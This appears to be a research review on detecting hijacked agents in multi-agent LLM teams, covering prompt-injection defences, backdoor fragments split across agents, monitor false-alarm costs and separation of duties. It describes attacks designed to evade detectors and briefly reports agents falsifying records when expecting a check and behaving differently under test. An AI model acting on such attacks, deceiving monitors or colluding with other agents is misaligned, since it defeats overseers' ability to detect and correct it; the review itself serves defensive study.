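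The AgentShield tests used single agents, not teams, on simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The data the agents read contained hidden instructions from an attacker, written in English, Kurdish, Arabic or a mixture of English and Kurdish. AgentShield raised an alarm in 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and in all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no alarms in 485 benign runs with GPT-4o-mini.

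Although the method is called "deception-based detection", its decoys contributed less than its list of approved values. On GPT-4o-mini, the list fired 120 times and the fake tools 15 times. The planted credentials never fired in the standard tests because the agents did not browse the files that contained them. The list works well for bank transfers, where an operator can name every permitted account, but would be much harder to write for an agent that researches topics on the open web.

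The meaning of "successful" is also unclear. Rassul and Rashid report elsewhere in the paper that no attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded even without a defence, so the 125 successes must include attacks in which the agent started to obey but did not achieve the attacker's goal.

AgentShield's designers also wrote 48 attacks specifically to get past it, some using full knowledge of how it works. On GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield detected all 43 runs in which such an attack succeeded, and on GPT-5-mini none succeeded. It missed 5 of 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. These results are encouraging because, in earlier research the designers cite, attackers who knew the defence defeated all 12 systems tested, with success rates above 90%. But an outsider might try attacks that the designers did not think of.

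In a team, a decoy would identify the agent that touched it, which may not be the one the attacker hijacked. If the researcher in the software team passed on an instruction to use a fake tool, the coder would set off the alarm. The attack in the original example would not touch a decoy, because installing packages is part of the coder's normal work, but a list of approved packages would stop it.

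### Attacks split across several agents

An attacker can divide a harmful program among several agents so that no agent holds all of it. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied how early a monitor could flag such an attack. In their teams, a manager agent assigned work to three specialists. Some of the specialists' tools added an encrypted fragment of the harmful program to their normal output. After the run, software outside the team collected the fragments and, if it had all four, ran the program. The agents did their ordinary work throughout, and no single step revealed the whole attack.

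The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five open models. The attack succeeded in 428 runs. In another 553, the tools added program fragments but the program never ran, and the remaining 1,101 contained no fragments. The detector calculated simple statistics, such as how random the text looked, from the log of every agent's reasoning, actions and tool output up to the current step. A classifier trained on labelled runs then converted these statistics into a probability of attack.

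It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in runs that averaged 14 steps. Almost none of these alarms came before the first fragment, when there was nothing to find. An operator could therefore have stopped nearly every attack, but only if a trusted system stood between the agents and the software that assembled the program.

The detector's false alarm rate depends on whether alarms about failed attacks count as false. It was 1.1% for runs without fragments but 27.6% for all runs in which the attack did not succeed. At the 27.6% rate, about 456 of the detector's 882 alarms would be false, a precision of 48%. But roughly 444 of those came from runs in which an attack had started and failed. A security team would surely want to know about these attacks, and counting them as real raises precision to about 99%.

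The detector had little need to combine evidence from several agents, since a simpler one that examined only the latest tool output did just as well. Encrypted text is easy to spot because it is long and looks nothing like a weather report or a table of salaries. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the encrypted fragments as ordinary words and stopped the detectors from using the length of the output, the detector that used the whole log caught 44% of attacks and the simpler one 30%, both at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Evidence from earlier steps therefore helps when an attack is well disguised, but it doesn't make up for losing the clues of length and appearance.

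Changing the tools hurt detection here too. A detector trained on agents that used weather and news services caught almost no attacks on agents that searched a database. It still tended to score attacked runs higher than safe ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, but its threshold was wrong for the new kind of text. Anomaly detectors trained only on clean runs did poorly even when the tools stayed the same, with areas below 0.7. AgentDoG, a general safety monitor for agents, flagged 92% of all runs, attacked or not.

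### Comparing published results

Detection and false alarm rates are available for only some of these methods. The figures for the first three in the table come from the same tests by Xu and colleagues. The other figures come from tests with different attacks and measure different things.

| Detector | What it examines | Detection rate | False alarm rate | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, in rounds | Messages | 78–82% | 20–26% | Isolates the agent |
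| G-Safeguard, asynchronous | Messages | 49–55% | 45–50% | Isolates the agent |
| BlindGuard, in rounds | Messages | 59–63% | 30–35% | Isolates the agent |
| BlindGuard, asynchronous | Messages | 37–42% | 52–56% | Isolates the agent |
| AcMAS, in rounds | Activations | 93–95% | 4–6% | Corrects the response |
| AcMAS, asynchronous | Activations | 92–94% | 5–7% | Corrects the response |
| AgentShield | Single agents' tool calls | 91–100% of successful attacks | 0 in 485 runs | Raises an alarm |
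| Fernandez Arias and colleagues | Log of the whole team | 99.5% of successful attacks | 1.1% of runs without fragments | Could stop the run |

In their main comparisons, the XG-Guard, INFA-Guard and PropGuard papers report the share of agents misled after three rounds. All three tested GPT-4o-mini in randomly linked teams on the same sets of questions and tool tasks, so their results look easy to compare.

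| Defence | Source of the result | Commonsense questions | Tool attacks | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pan and colleagues | 38% | 32% | 27% |
| None | Zhou and colleagues | 59% | 68% | 38% |
| None | Yan and colleagues | 45% | 48% | 46% |
| G-Safeguard | Pan and colleagues | 19% | 6% | 4% |
| G-Safeguard | Zhou and colleagues | 32% | 13% | 18% |
| G-Safeguard | Yan and colleagues | 27% | 25% | 18% |
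| INFA-Guard | Zhou and colleagues | 23% | 2% | 6% |
| INFA-Guard | Yan and colleagues | 29% | 18% | 12% |

Even without a defence, the same kind of attack on the same model misled twice as many agents in one paper as in another. The set-ups must therefore differ substantially, so results from different papers can't be compared directly. INFA-Guard prevented 97% of the harm from tool attacks in its developers' own tests, but 63% in Yan and colleagues' tests.

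This can happen without anyone testing unfairly, because developers know how to adjust their own detector, may run a competitor's with its default settings, and choose which attacks to include. None of these detectors for agents has gone through a test like PRODIGAL's, in which a separate red team invented the attacks.

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and benchmarks on the security of agent teams and identified comparable metrics as an open problem. For example, papers define "attack success rate" differently. In the INFA-Guard paper it is the share of agents that behave maliciously or give wrong answers, including by honest mistake. In the AcMAS paper it is the probability that an attack achieves its intended result, and in the AgentShield paper it is how often an agent carries out the attacker's action. If a compromised agent in a team of five persuades one other agent but the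 remaining three outvote them, the rate is 40% by INFA-Guard's definition but could be zero by AcMAS's.

### Precision when attacks are rare

On the maths problems, when the team worked in rounds, AcMAS had a detection rate of 95%, a false alarm rate of 5% and a precision of 95%. By Bayes' theorem, these figures are consistent only if about half of the tested cases were attacks. That share is higher than the 40% upper limit Xu and colleagues give for their main experiments, and far higher than most operators should expect. The table shows the detector's precision at other base rates.

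| Share of cases that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Six in seven alarms are real when a quarter of agents are compromised. That share falls to about one in 54 if one run in 1,000 is compromised and the detector gives one verdict per run.

Precision is even lower if the detector judges every agent separately, as AcMAS does. If one run in 1,000 contains one compromised agent in a team of eight, the base rate is 1 in 8,000 agents and precision falls to about 0.2%. False alarms also accumulate over a run. With a 5% false alarm rate for each agent in each round and independent errors, 34% of uncompromised teams would set off at least one alarm in the first round and 71% within three rounds. Errors are probably not independent, since an unusual task could make the whole team look strange at once. Fewer runs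 would then have false alarms, but those runs would have more of them.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, half of the alarms will be real only if the false alarm rate is about 0.1% or lower. Few of these tests were large enough to establish a rate that low. Rassul and Rashid had no false alarms in 485 runs, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 0.79%. At that rate, with a detection rate of 90.7%, 10% of alarms would be real. By the same method, they would need about 3,800 innocent runs without an alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

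High precision in a test with many attackers is still useful if an operator already has reason to suspect a team. If an investigator knows that one of four agents leaked a password, the base rate is 25%, and an AcMAS alarm would be right about 86% of the time. The detector could therefore be a good choice for investigating the few runs that other evidence has singled out, even though it may be a poor one for watching every run.

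### Changing teams and recovery

Most of these tests also fix the team's membership for the whole run. Yang and colleagues point out that agents in real systems can create new agents, pass on permissions and change whom they talk to. Claims such as "works with up to 50% of agents compromised" then mean little unless the operator controls who can join. If three agents in a team of eight are compromised (38%) and create five more under their control, eight of 13 are compromised (62%), without the attacker turning any honest agent. New agents also have no history to compare their behaviour with.

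Yang and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a defence works should state which route of attack it blocks, what it can observe, what it can change and when, which parts of the system it has to trust, and what can be recovered if it fails. By these criteria, AcMAS observes a great deal about one agent but nothing about where a false belief came from. A detector that reads the whole log observes much more of the team, but it needs a complete and unfalsified log, which operators cannot assume they have after the falsified records in the Hugging Face incident.

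Researchers have studied recovery much less than the spread of attacks, especially when memories, files, permissions or newly created agents remain after the first compromise. AcMAS, for example, corrects a response but not the poisoned memory behind it, so it may have to correct the agent each time the agent reads that memory. PropGuard goes furthest by repairing the source and rerunning the later steps, but its tests mostly measure a team's answers at the end of a discussion.

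A fuller test would let an attack run long enough to change files, memories and permissions before the detector responds. With the attacker gone, the researchers would then give the team new tasks and compare it with a team that had never been attacked. If the first team still did more harm, some effect of the attack would have remained after the clean-up.

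## What monitoring and false alarms cost

How much harm a 5% false alarm rate does depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst reads a log for two minutes and dismisses the alarm, the innocent person never hears about it, but a suspension may end that person's career. Monitoring also affects people who never set off an alarm, because they know someone is watching.

### Loyal employees under suspicion

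Several US agencies that handle secrets screen their staff with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90, which is better than it expected of real polygraph screening.

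| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | False alarms per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 200 |
| High | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 20 |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, yet eight of the ten spies pass. With the low threshold, investigators have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed. Doctors face a similar problem when they screen for a rare disease, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. No more accurate test exists to follow a failed polygraph. The council therefore advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee.

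Polygraph screening takes up investigators' time, and the National Research Council also expected it to lower morale, prompt resignations, and deter good candidates who fear a false result. An agency that trusts the test too much may relax its other precautions, which helps the spies who pass. The council based these expectations on reasoning and did not quantify them. Its accuracy estimates are also shaky, because all 57 studies behind them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, rather than the vague questions that examiners ask in routine screening.

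The FBI was convinced that a spy for Moscow worked at the CIA and wrongly settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. The spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent. According to CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley had exposed a suspected spy at the State Department, and somebody then warned the Russians. Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the case and that investigators had eliminated everyone but him.

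The FBI searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and followed him around the clock. When he passed a polygraph test, the investigators concluded that he was skilled enough to beat it, according to his lawyer. An FBI agent posing as a Russian then offered to smuggle him out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and the investigators took this as further evidence of his skill. This reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. The probability of guilt before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result, so if failing raises it, passing must lower it.

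In August 1999 the investigators confronted Kelley and told his family and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. The CIA suspended him with pay for about 18 months. The FBI later cleared him, and he went back to work. Much of this account comes from Kelley and his lawyer. The official who ran the investigation told CBS that the focus on Kelley had been justified.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), which doesn't name Kelley, is more measured but also damning. It accepts that the FBI's first choice of suspect was understandable, but finds that investigators became so committed to it that they neglected other possibilities. Senior managers who had serious doubts let a 70-page report that expressed none of them go to the Justice Department. During this search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary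 inquiry into any of its own employees until it identified Hanssen in late 2000.

Hanssen had stopped spying in 1991. In spring 1999 he came across, in the FBI's computer system, the investigation of Kelley, the CIA officer. This and his debts led him to contact the Russians again in July. He last delivered documents successfully in November 2000, so most of Kelley's suspension fell within Hanssen's final period of spying. A false alarm can therefore make a miss more harmful, because investigators who think they have found the culprit look less hard for anyone else.

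Fear of false alarms also weakened security at the FBI. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, FBI security managers proposed random polygraph tests, but senior management refused, largely because of the risk to innocent staff. Hanssen never took a polygraph test in his 25 years at the bureau. Based on the council's table, a high-threshold test would probably have missed him, but he said in debriefings after his arrest that he would not have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Requiring all staff to disclose their finances does not single anyone out as a suspect, and Hanssen told the inspector general's staff that having to do so would have deterred him most.

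### Analysts who see mostly false alarms

Large organisations send their computer alarms to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones are real. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in these centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Some worked in centres that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. Software first combines alerts into a smaller number of alarms. Without this step, analysts who divided the alerts equally would have less than six seconds for each one in an eight-hour shift.

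The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent found a real threat in only one of every 100 alerts investigated, but another found 50 in every 200. The paper reports that most of what analysts call false positives are "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly spots what it was built to spot but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One centre had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off without missing real attacks. Better detection software would not prevent these false alarms unless it also had information about what the customer sold.

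The study recorded analysts' opinions and did not measure how many attacks they miss. It gives the example of the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system flagged the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the software automatically. Security teams often do this because they don't trust a system with many false alarms to act on its own. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that security staff did not consider false alarms a significant problem, so experiences evidently vary.

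Yang (2024) examined records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose network monitor produced 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022. The centre's staff wrote 227 reports of real attacks from 2002 to 2022. That is about 23 million alerts and 11 attacks a year, although one attack can set off many alerts.

Controlled experiments show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to expect none and stopped searching sooner. If analysts missed real alarms at the same rates, and their detector flagged 90%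 of attacks, they would catch 84% of all attacks when half of the alarms were real, but only 63% when one in 100 was.

Reading a log is different from searching a picture, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the experiment suggests that false alarms waste time and also lower the detection rate of the whole system. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert afterwards. A security team could do something similar by mixing known attacks into its analysts' work.

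### How employees react to monitoring

Much of the research on reactions to monitoring is about employers tracking performance, not looking for spies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). Their performance was no better (−0.01), and they showed slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as working slowly or wasting resources (0.09).

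These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that about 54% of the monitored employees and 46% of the others were in the worse-behaved half of the workforce. The direction of cause is also uncertain in surveys, because employers may monitor most where staff already misbehave. However, Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies underestimate the effects on satisfaction and stress in real workplaces.

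Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that staff had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, argue that monitoring can make people feel less responsible for what they do, and therefore more willing to break rules. According to EQ Consultants' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, which reprints the researchers' own summary, they first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property and steal equipment. The researchers then told half of another 200 people that they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave all 200 a series of tasks and a chance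 to cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more. This makes it more plausible that monitoring causes some of the misconduct, though cheating on a task is a much smaller offence than sabotage.

Control can reduce effort even when nobody is being accused. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld gave each player acting as a worker 120 points to share with an employer, who received double whatever the worker gave. The employer could require a minimum gift or leave the worker free. Workers gave 17.5 points on average when the employer imposed a minimum of 10, compared with 23 when the employer chose not to. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment with 476 participants in 2012 and found the same resentment, but it was usually too weak to cancel out the benefit of the minimum.

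Other studies have found that monitoring deters misconduct. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. The restaurants installed it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Identifiable theft fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%. IT Business Edge's *Big Brother Brings Big Benefit and Big Questions to the Workplace* reports that most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour, not from dismissals.

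These findings are easier to reconcile if employees differ. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes research by Rebitzer, Sanders and others that distinguishes employees who cheat whenever it benefits them from those whose conscience restrains them as long as they feel well treated. Strict monitoring restrains the first group but can erode the second group's goodwill. The restaurant software also looked for one specific offence and could prove it, whereas staff mostly take general surveillance as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them. None of these studies measured serious insider attacks, so it is still unknown whether monitoring prevents more of them than it provokes.

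### Choosing an alarm threshold

Whoever sets an alarm threshold has to weigh these costs against the cost of a missed attack. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the expected cost per case is

cost = b × (1 − d) × M + (1 − b) × f × F

Lowering the threshold raises both d and f, so there are fewer misses and more false alarms. In the polygraph table, the low threshold catches six more spies than the high one but puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion, or about 260 for each extra spy. The low threshold is therefore better only if missing a spy does more than about 260 times as much harm as suspecting a loyal employee.

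Hanssen's spying contributed to at least three executions and did hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of damage. The low threshold is easily justified if a false alarm leads to a few hours of discreet checking, but much less obviously so if it leads to what happened to Kelley. The National Research Council considered this a value judgement that elected officials or their appointees should make.

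The best threshold also depends on the base rate. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, a missed attack costs it $5,000, and a false alarm costs $20 of a reviewer's time. Its detector has three settings:

- strict, which catches 50% of attacks and flags 0.1% of innocent tasks
- medium, which catches 80% and flags 1%
- loose, which catches 95% and flags 10%

The table shows the expected daily cost of each setting.

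| Share of tasks under attack | No detector | Strict | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500,000 | $250,200 | $102,000 | **$44,800** |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $25,200 | **$12,000** | $22,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | **$2,700** | $3,000 | $20,200 |

Each base rate has a different best setting (in bold). When attacks are rarest, the loose setting costs four times as much as having no detector, although it catches nearly every attack.

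The same reasoning gives a rule for a single alarm. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, acting on it is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

With the costs above, a reviewer should look at any alarm that has more than a 0.4% chance of being real. Shutting the agents down and abandoning $2,000 worth of work should require a chance above 29%. So an alarm can justify a quick look without justifying a shutdown, which is essentially the council's advice about failed polygraph tests.

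The example treats every false alarm as equally expensive, but a reviewer who has already dismissed hundreds will read the next alert less carefully. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the loose setting produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If fatigue made reviewers overlook 30% of the real attacks flagged at that setting, the daily cost would rise from $22,500 to about $36,700. In most organisations the costs and the base rate are guesses, so it is sensible to try several values and see whether the best setting changes.

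### Waiting for a second alarm

A security team can also reduce false alarms by waiting for further signals before it acts. Under a simple version called an m-strike policy, it acts once a user has set off a fixed number of alarms, m. For example, a detector might catch 90% of insiders and wrongly flag 5% of innocent people at each check, in a group where one person in 1,000 is an insider. Someone who sets off one alarm then has a 1.8% chance of being an insider. The chance rises to 24% after alarms in two out of two checks, and to 85% after three out of three. But only 73% of insiders would set off all three.

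This calculation assumes that an innocent person's false alarms are independent, but often they aren't. The furniture seller's hundredth alarm is no more worrying than the first, because every alarm has the same harmless cause. A second signal of a different kind, such as an unexplained bank deposit after an unusual search, is much stronger evidence.

Waiting also gives a real attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the optimal time for a security team to wait after an alarm. The exact solution is hard to apply in many situations, so the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule behaved much like the exact solution and did better than both m-strike policies and a policy based directly on Bayes' theorem.

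The AI incidents of 2026 show that whether an operator can safely wait for a second alarm depends on how fast the attack is. OpenAI had serious alarms on 27 June and 4 July, so a rule that ended the test after the second would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion with a week to spare. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, by contrast, fifteen machines installed the malicious package within about an hour. Against attacks that fast, an operator could respond to the first alarm with a reversible step that causes little disruption, such as blocking the agent's internet access, and wait for more evidence before a full shutdown.

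### The costs in agent teams

An agent has no career or family for a false accusation to harm. An operator can pause it, test a copy and put the original back to work, and as far as anyone knows it will not hold a grudge. But a wrongly suspected agent's work may still suffer. In Xu and colleagues' test, isolating flagged specialists left almost a third of the tasks unfinished.

Even a fairly accurate detector would make many healthy tasks fail if it removed every agent it flagged. Suppose each of five specialists has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm during a task, and the task fails if any of them is removed. If the errors are independent, 23% of healthy tasks would fail. If one task in 1,000 were attacked, the operator would ruin more than 200 healthy tasks to stop at most one attack. Removing flagged agents therefore makes sense only if an attack does more than 200 times as much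 damage as a failed task. Having the flagged agent write its response again, as Xu and colleagues' own method does, would be far less wasteful, since a false alarm would then usually mean one extra response.

Monitoring also uses computing power. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic screened a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The screening added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Those figures are for conversations with a single model, and a monitor for a team may have to read much more because evidence can be spread over several agents and steps. If it rereads the whole log after every step of a 14-step run, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 steps' worth of text, 7.5 times as much as reading the log once at the end. Storing intermediate results can reduce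 this repeated processing.

Reading the log once at the end is cheaper than checking every action, but by then any harm has already happened. A monitor that must approve each action first can prevent harm, but the team has to wait for it. At two seconds a check, a 14-step run takes 28 seconds longer. That delay hardly matters for a report due tomorrow, but it could be unacceptable for an agent that answers customers by phone.

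Developers' figures suggest that human attention is the resource in shortest supply. Anthropic's search for further incidents in 2026 flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude read them. This saves people's time, but someone must then decide how far to trust the reviewing model. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion faced the same decision.

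Requests for permission wear people out much as alarms do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user before it takes certain actions, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. Someone who almost always clicks "yes" is in the position of Wolfe's volunteers and may well miss the rare request that should worry them. Limiting what an agent can do reduces the number of requests as well as the potential harm. In 2025 Anthropic found that confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, cut requests by 84% in internal use.

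Benign triggers will also be common in agent teams. OpenAI's June alarm was real but easy to mistake for a benign trigger because the agents were supposed to be hacking.

Some agents react to monitoring, so an operator can't assume that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it expects a check. Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it suspected a test, which looks a little like deterrence, but some of OpenAI's agents responded to an expected check by falsifying records.

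If a monitor reads everything an agent reads, that will include employees' emails, drafts and complaints. Staff may come to feel that their employer is using the agents to watch them, even if it only wanted to monitor the agents.

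## Separation of duties in formal models

When a company pays a supplier, one employee usually requests the payment, another approves it, and a third later reconciles it by comparing the company's records with the bank's. An employee who did all three could pay an invented supplier and hide the theft in the accounts. One accountant who had sole charge of her client's accounts paid a fictitious employee for six years. When three people share the work, a lone thief can succeed only if an honest colleague makes a mistake. This protection works even if nobody suspects the thief, so it avoids many of the drawbacks of monitoring.

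*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this principle separation of privilege and credits it to Roger Needham, who pointed out in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people hold the keys, deceiving or corrupting one person is not enough to open the lock. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

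Clark and Wilson applied the principle to business in 1987, as Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) recount in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but it cannot verify that the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson proposed having different people carry out different parts of a transaction, to keep the records consistent with the real world. In the three-agent software team, the code and the shared memory both reflected the researcher's false note, so comparing them added a step but did not check the note against the facts.

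### Static and dynamic rules

Under static separation, nobody may hold two conflicting roles, such as requester and approver. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles but may not use both on the same item, so an employee could request one payment and approve another. In 1990 Nash and Poland described a dynamic rule from commercial practice that the controls in the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce on their own.

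A more general rule requires at least k people to complete a task. If the task needs n permissions, the rule holds when no group of k − 1 people has all n permissions between them.

Li and colleagues illustrate separation of duties with a purchase that has four steps: ordering the goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and paying. The company wants the whole purchase to require at least three people, and ordering and paying to require at least two. Alice can check deliveries and pay, Bob can order and record invoices, and Carl can only order. Nobody can both order and pay, so the company meets its second rule. But Alice and Bob can complete the whole purchase together, which breaks the first rule.

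Static separation stops a person from holding two conflicting permissions at once, but it leaves a loophole when people change roles. Suppose Bob orders some goods, then moves to a job in which he can pay suppliers but no longer order. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at the same time. The company can prevent this by cancelling his open orders when he moves, or by checking payments against a history of who did what. A rule that only forbids using both roles in one login session is weaker still, because Bob could log out and log in again under the other role. An operator who restarts an agent in a new role could open the same loopholes, especially if the logs identify sessions and not agents.

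Checking a minimum-number rule can take a lot of computation because there may be many groups to examine. In a company of 100 people, a two-person rule requires 100 checks, one for each person. A three-person rule requires 4,950, one for each pair, and a six-person rule requires about 75 million. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This matters little when the required number of people is small or when the team is small, since ten agents form only 1,023 possible groups.

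As a simpler safeguard, companies often declare certain roles mutually exclusive. A computer can quickly check that nobody holds two mutually exclusive roles. Whether these exclusions enforce the intended separation of duties depends on which permissions each role carries, and checking that is also coNP-complete, even for a two-person rule. If someone later adds the payment permission to the ordering role, one person can order and pay without violating any exclusion.

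Li and colleagues also assume that having one permission never lets a person use another. Agent teams often violate this assumption, since an agent that cannot send money may be able to persuade one that can. An agent that can create other agents might create its own approver. The operator therefore has to count both the permissions an agent holds and those it can use through other agents.

### When the rules stop the work

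Rules can be so strict that nobody can finish the task. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, studied the workflow satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of people to steps obeys all the rules. Suppose three different people must request, approve and reconcile each payment, and a company has four employees with these permissions:

| Employee | Request | Approve | Reconcile |
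|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | No | Yes | Yes |

Normally, Ana requests, Cara approves and Dev reconciles. If Dev is ill, payments stop, even though three people remain for the three steps and each step still has someone qualified. Cara is the only one left who can approve or reconcile, and she may not do both.

*Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) likens such a deadlock to a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable. Dos Santos and Ranise (2017) point out that the staff can then finish the task only by violating the policy. For example, Cara might borrow Dev's password.

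Letting Ben approve payments as well would solve the problem without hiring anyone. If Dev were away, Ana could request a payment, Ben could approve it and Cara could reconcile it, and the company could cope with any single absence. This works only under dynamic separation, because Ben would hold two conflicting roles.

Who requests the payment also matters. If Ben requests it in the morning and Dev goes home at noon, Cara is again the only person who can finish it. If Ana had requested it, Ben could have approved it. Wang and Li therefore distinguish absences known at the start from those that begin during the work. Checking whether a company can cope with the latter is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than NP-complete ones.

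Finding a valid assignment of people to steps is NP-complete, even if the only rules are that certain steps must be done by different people. But most tasks have few steps. In a task with k steps, any step that at least k people can do will always have someone free, so a planner only has to search the steps with fewer candidates. That leaves at most kᵏ combinations, which is 27 for three steps and 3,125 for five.

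Wang and Li also allow rules about relationships, such as one that bars close relatives from checking each other's work because they are more likely to collude. An operator of AI agents can fix a shortage of approvers in seconds by starting another copy of an existing one, but two copies of the same model are more alike than human relatives, so the same concern about collusion applies to them.

### Why reviewers must be independent

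How much a second reviewer adds depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of attacks. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same attacks. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the definition of correlation is

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

Solving for the joint miss rate gives

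P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each of two reviewers misses 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of attacks (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055).

| Correlation | Attacks that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many attacks get past both reviewers as when they err independently. The team would do slightly better with a second reviewer who missed half of all attacks but erred independently, since 5% of attacks would then get past both. An operator may therefore gain more by choosing a different model as the second reviewer than by choosing a more accurate one.

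Correlations of this size are realistic for language models that judge answers or label data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.21 among ten judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average of 0.53 within model families. Both figures are for ordinary errors. The correlation could be higher under attack, because an attacker can search for a text that fools one copy of a model and expect it to fool the others.

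Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. *SynthAVE* estimates how many independent votes n correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten votes are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than two.

The first formula also applies to dishonesty. If one employee in 1,000 would steal, and employees became dishonest independently, one pair in a million would consist of two thieves. But conspirators recruit one another, so dishonesty is probably correlated. A correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of two thieves to about one in 10,000, a hundred times as high, and the same correlation would multiply the chance by even more if dishonesty were rarer.

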